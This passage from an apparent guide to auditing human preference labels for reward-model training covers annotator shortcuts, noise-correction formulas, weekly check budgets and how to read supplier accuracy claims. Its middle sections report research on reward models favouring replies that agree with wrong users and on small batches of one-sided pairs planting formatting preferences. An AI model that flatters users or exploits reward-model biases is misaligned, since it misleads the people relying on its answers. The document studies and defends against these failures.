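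Annotators will also adapt to whatever the developer measures. They can wait before clicking to meet a minimum time per item, and they can scroll if the software logs scrolling. Rzeszotarski and Kittur made scrolling harder to fake by counting a long run of it as a single event.

Paying for consistency could do the most harm. Suppose annotators earn a bonus for giving the same answer on at least 18 of 20 plain repeats, and δ is 0.3. A fully careful annotator would earn it about 40% of the time, while one who always picks the longer response would earn it every time.

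## Combining the checks within a budget

Anyone who runs an annotation project or buys labels from a supplier has to decide how much checking to pay for. That depends on how much poor labels harm the trained model, and some kinds of poor labels do far more harm than others.

### What random errors cost

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the harm from wrong labels by introducing them on purpose. They had a small language model write pairs of summaries and pairs of chat replies, and treated a larger reward model's choices as the correct labels. They then flipped a chosen share of those labels, trained the small model on the result, and counted how often the reward model preferred the small model's new responses to its old ones.

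When fewer than 30% of labels were flipped, raising the flip rate by ten percentage points lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% but became harmful at 50%, where the labels carry no information.

Random clicking gets a clear pair right half the time, so a flip rate of 30% corresponds to random clicking on 60% of items. If two of 20 annotators clicked at random all week, they would flip only about 5% of the team's labels. This evidence suggests the model would be only slightly worse, though the company would be paying two people for random labels. However, the models tested were small by today's standards, and the errors were simulated.

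Newer experiments also show a gradual decline. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some of a reward model's training labels with random ones. With a quarter of the labels random, the model scored 0.804 on RewardBench, close to its score on undamaged data. With half random it scored 0.757, and with all random it scored 0.532, little better than guessing. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) tested direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They found that quality fell steadily as more preference labels were flipped.

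Real datasets may contain a lot of noise. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates it at 39% for HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human labels from Anthropic. Such estimates can include honest disagreement, so the figure doesn't show that annotators were careless on 39% of the pairs.

Buying more labels isn't a dependable remedy. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* team added 12 million uncurated pairs to its initial set and saw almost no improvement.

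### Why a shared shortcut does more damage

Random errors weaken the preferences in the data without reversing them, so a developer who knows the flip rate can correct for it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, build such a correction into training. For a single pair, it amounts to

```
careful share = (observed share - flip rate) / (1 - 2 × flip rate)
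```

In the example of the two poems, replacing 40% of the labels with coin flips reduced A's share from 73% to 64%. The flip rate is 20%, and the formula turns 64% back into 73%. When the 40% came from people who always picked the longer poem, A's share fell to 44%. The formula then lowers it to 40%, even further from the true 73%, because the errors all favor B.

Training can then amplify the error. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze this for models that agree with users who are wrong. In a simplified version of their model, if responses of each kind all get the same score, training changes how often the language model writes each kind as follows:

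```
odds after training = odds before training × exp(β × score gap)
```

Here β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose careful annotators have no preference between long and short responses, and the language model writes each half the time. If a fifth of annotators click at random, the score gap stays at zero. If that fifth always picks the longer response instead, longer responses win 60% of comparisons and score 0.41 higher.

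| Training strength β | Long responses if a fifth click at random | Long responses if a fifth always pick the longer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 5 | 50% | 88% |
| 10 | 50% | 98% |

Shapira and colleagues tested the idea on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the best-scoring reply from larger and larger batches, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others.

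A few one-sided labels can be enough to create a preference in a reward model. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on data with every example containing a list removed. When two responses differed only in list formatting, the model scored the list version higher 51% of the time. After they added pairs in which the list always won, equal to 0.7% of the data, the new model scored the list version higher 77.5% of the time. The same share of pairs favoring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

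That 0.7% was at most about 500 pairs, which one annotator could label in half a week. But the two responses in each added pair differed only in formatting, and no other pairs in the data involved formatting. In ordinary data, where formatting varies along with everything else, it would probably take more pairs.

Annotation errors are dangerous when they favor a feature the reward model can recognize. Other systematic errors can be less harmful. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, for example, a systematic shift in the ratings barely changed the reward model's scores. Gao, Alon and Metzler found that three types of noise did similar harm at the same flip rate, but none of the three consistently favored one kind of response.

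Annotators' working conditions could also produce shared errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long exposure to distressing material might shift what a whole team rewards, perhaps towards emotionally validating replies. Checks based on agreement would miss such a shift. The paper proposes ways to test the idea but has no measurements yet.

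### Which check catches which fault

Because the faults differ, a company gains more from several kinds of check than from a large amount of one.

| Kind of poor work | Golden items | Repeat items | Second label | Expert review of reasons | Engagement record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random clicking | Yes | Yes | Yes, on clear pairs | Usually | If very fast |
| Shortcut rule | Only where the rule picks the wrong response | Only if altered | Not if colleagues share it | Sometimes | If it tracks the right feature |
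| Misread instructions | Yes, with several items per rule | No | Unless colleagues misread them too | Yes | No |
| Lack of expertise | Only with expert answer keys | No | Only if the colleague is an expert | Yes | No |
| Submitting a chatbot's choices | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes |

No check in the last row is dependable. Asking annotators to explain a few recent choices in a live conversation may work better, because it is harder to hide pasting a question into a chatbot. Interviewing every annotator weekly would take too long, but a company could do it once a month or after another check raises a concern.

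### A weekly plan for 20 annotators

Suppose a company has 20 annotators who each label 1,000 ordinary pairs a week, and most of the pairs are clear. It could add these checks:

| Check | Per annotator | Whole team |
|---|---|---|
| Golden items | 50 | 1,000 |
| Repeat items | 50 | 1,000 |
| Second labels on colleagues' pairs | 100 | 2,000 |
| Expert reviews of written reasons | 20 | 400 |

The golden items, repeats and second labels add 200 labels per annotator, or 20%. At ten minutes each, the expert reviews take about 67 hours a week, nearly two full-time jobs.

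With these numbers, about a week of data on clear pairs can distinguish a fully careful annotator from one who guesses on a fifth of the items. Either the 50 golden items or the 50 repeats would be roughly enough alone, at the same error rates as in an expert audit. Using second labels instead would take about 98 of them, because two careful people disagree with each other more often than either disagrees with a correct answer key.

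The content of each check matters as much as the number of items. At least ten of the golden items should have a polished wrong answer, and the company should score them separately. Of the 50 repeats, 40 could swap the order of the responses and ten could reverse which response is longer, which gives enough length-reversed repeats for a useful test after about three weeks. The second labels should come from many colleagues, so that one careless person can't make another look bad. Experts should record their own choice before they see the annotator's.

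Someone also has to write the length-reversed repeats, 200 a week for the whole team. A language model could draft them, but a person has to check that the content hasn't changed, and the 67 hours don't include that work. An engagement record needs no extra labels.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* estimates its cost at $0.10 to $0.70 per labeled pair, which would put the 4,000 extra labels at $400 to $2,800 a week. If experts earn $60 an hour, their reviews would cost about $4,000, more than all the extra labels. A company that can't afford this could halve the reviews and use most of the rest to check annotators whom cheaper checks have flagged. It should still assign some reviews at random, because an annotator with a good shortcut may never trigger the cheaper checks.

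Smaller projects have to wait longer for the same certainty. The Skywork team's fewer than 20 annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, so 4,000 extra labels would have more than doubled a week's work. If an annotator labels 125 pairs a week and 5% are golden, collecting 50 golden results takes eight weeks.

A company might also save money by skipping some repeated labels. *Minority Reports* (2025) describes a method that decides in advance which labels to skip, and it can cut annotation costs by 35% while preserving over 99.9% of majority verdicts. This works well when the majority is right, but when two responses are close in quality, the developer also needs to know how many annotators disagreed with the majority.

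### When most pairs are close

If 70% of the pairs are close, a random 100 second labels will include only about 30 clear pairs, and the other 70 will reveal almost nothing about who was careful. The company can redistribute the same 200 labels:

| Check, per annotator | Most pairs clear | Most pairs close |
|---|---|---|
| Golden items | 50 | 30 |
| Repeats with the order swapped | 40 | 40 |
| Repeats with lengths reversed | 10 | 30 |
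| Labels on colleagues' pairs | 100, one extra label per pair | 100, five extra labels per pair |
| Expert reviews of reasons | 20, from all pairs | 20, from close pairs |

Golden items now make up a smaller share of the work, so detecting an annotator who guesses on a fifth of the items takes nearly two weeks instead of one.

The extra labels now serve mainly to show which pairs are close. The 2,000 extra labels give 400 pairs six labels each, instead of 2,000 pairs two each. All six labels will match on about 74% of pairs that split careful annotators 95–5, but on only about 5% of pairs that split them 60–40. The developer can train the reward model on the individual labels, which preserve how divided people were.

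Collecting several labels per pair also reduces the number of pairs that must be rewritten for length-reversed repeats. Six people have already labeled each of the 400 pairs, so one rewritten version can serve as a repeat for all six. Rewriting 100 of the pairs gives each of the 20 annotators 30 repeats, about as many as the company needs to detect someone who picks the longer response on 30% of items.

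Order-swapped repeats still catch annotators who choose by screen position. On close pairs, however, identifying someone who guesses on a fifth of the items could take about half a year at 40 repeats a week.

When only an expert can settle a pair, the company would do better to pay an expert to judge it than to pay for more checks on laypeople, which won't help with such pairs.

### What to do when a check raises a flag

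Some flags will be false alarms. If the company runs four independent checks each week, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, it will flag almost four of 20 careful annotators in an average week. Within a month, more than half of the 20 will have had at least one flag. If it acts only when two checks raise a flag in the same week, it will wrongly act against about one careful annotator every three or four weeks. A single weak signal therefore justifies looking more closely at an annotator's work, but not ending their contract.

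Even two flags may have the same innocent cause, since an annotator with unusual but sincere tastes might disagree with both colleagues and experts. A low golden score together with poor consistency on clear pairs is stronger evidence, because unusual taste doesn't explain either result.

The first step is to talk to the annotator. Liu and colleagues point out that poor labels often result from exhaustion or lack of expertise rather than bad intentions. A company can show the annotator a few of the disputed pairs and ask what they noticed. If several annotators receive the same flag at once, the company should first examine the instructions, workload and software. Daniel and colleagues list the task description, the interface and the requester's fairness among the factors that affect quality, and the company controls all three.

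Retraining makes sense for an annotator who misread an instruction, but it does little for one who lacks a degree in pharmacology. That person can move to other subjects and may do excellent work there.

The developer can also reduce the influence of labels it already has. Luo and colleagues do this with a reliability weight w for each label. If the reward model gives the annotator's choice a probability p, the adjusted probability is

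```
adjusted probability = w × p + (1 - w) × (1 - p)
```

A version from 2013 gives each annotator a single weight instead. For someone who flips a coin on the items they don't judge carefully, the weight should be (1 + η) / 2, so an annotator with η = 0.8 gets a weight of 0.9. If they choose a response that the model gave a 5% chance, the penalty falls from 3.0 to about 2.0, and the surprising label changes the model less. A random clicker gets a weight of 0.5, and their labels have no effect on the model. Someone who consistently chooses the worse response by mistake gets a weight of 0, which reverses their labels.

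Weighting each label separately is harder. Luo and colleagues prove that even someone who knows exactly how careful annotators would split on a pair can't reliably tell from one label whether it was flipped. If flipped and correct labels are equally common, the error rate is at least 5% on a pair that splits 95–5 and 40% on one that splits 60–40. Their method still worked well in tests with 10–30% flipped labels, but the proof that it is accurate assumes that the first trained model is roughly right. If a shortcut shared by annotators has shaped that model, the labels that differ from its predictions may be the careful ones.

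*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead estimates how the chance that a label is flipped depends on features such as length. This could help with a shortcut, provided the developer has chosen the right features and can tell a shortcut from a real preference.

Removing labels is a separate decision from removing an annotator. When Gao, Alon and Metzler dropped pairs on which their reward model wasn't confident, training improved if the label errors were mostly on close pairs, but not if they were random. To remove a random clicker's errors, a developer needs to know who made each label. The confidence threshold that consistently helped also removed more than half the pairs.

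Ending a contract is reasonable when several weeks of evidence point the same way, the annotator has had a chance to respond, and retraining has failed. Confirmed cheating, such as sabotage or forbidden chatbot use, may justify it sooner. The company then needs to decide what to do with the labels that person has produced since the last week their work looked sound.

### How to read "98% golden accuracy"

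A buyer who receives this figure from a supplier should first ask how many golden items it covers. If an annotator got 49 of 50 right, their true accuracy could plausibly be from about 90% to over 99%. An average can also hide a bad annotator. If nineteen people in a team of 20 score 99.5% and one scores 69.5%, the team averages 98%, even though the lowest scorer may be guessing on more than half of the items.

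The supplier may also have calculated the average after removing annotators who failed. That describes the remaining team fairly, but the delivered data may still include labels from those it removed. If annotators have seen the same golden items for months, they may have scored 98% partly by remembering the answers.

Even an honest 98% describes only work on clear pairs, and an annotator who always picks the more polished response might reach it. A buyer can ask for figures that are harder to achieve this way:

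| Figure to ask for | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on golden items where the more polished response is wrong | Whether annotators check the content |
| The lowest individual scores, with the number of items behind each | Whether the average hides careless people |
| Agreement on a random sample of pairs, before any filtering | How often annotators independently make the same choice |
| The share of labels discarded, and why | How much filtering improved the other figures |
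| Match rates on order-swapped and length-reversed repeats | Whether choices depend on position or length |
| How often each annotator picks the longer response on close pairs | Who may be following a rule |
| The share of labels made with AI, and how the supplier knows | Whether the buyer is getting human judgments |

Agreement between annotators can be suspiciously high. Suppose careful annotators would split 60–40 on 70% of the delivered pairs and 95–5 on the rest. Any two of them would then agree on about 64% of all pairs. A supplier that reports 95% agreement on those pairs has probably filtered the data or used annotators who rely on the same shortcut or chatbot.

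A buyer can also test the supplier by hiding 100 of its own golden pairs among the items it sends for labeling. Half of the pairs should include a polished wrong answer, and the supplier shouldn't have seen any of them before. The buyer can then compare the supplier's accuracy on each half with the advertised 98%.
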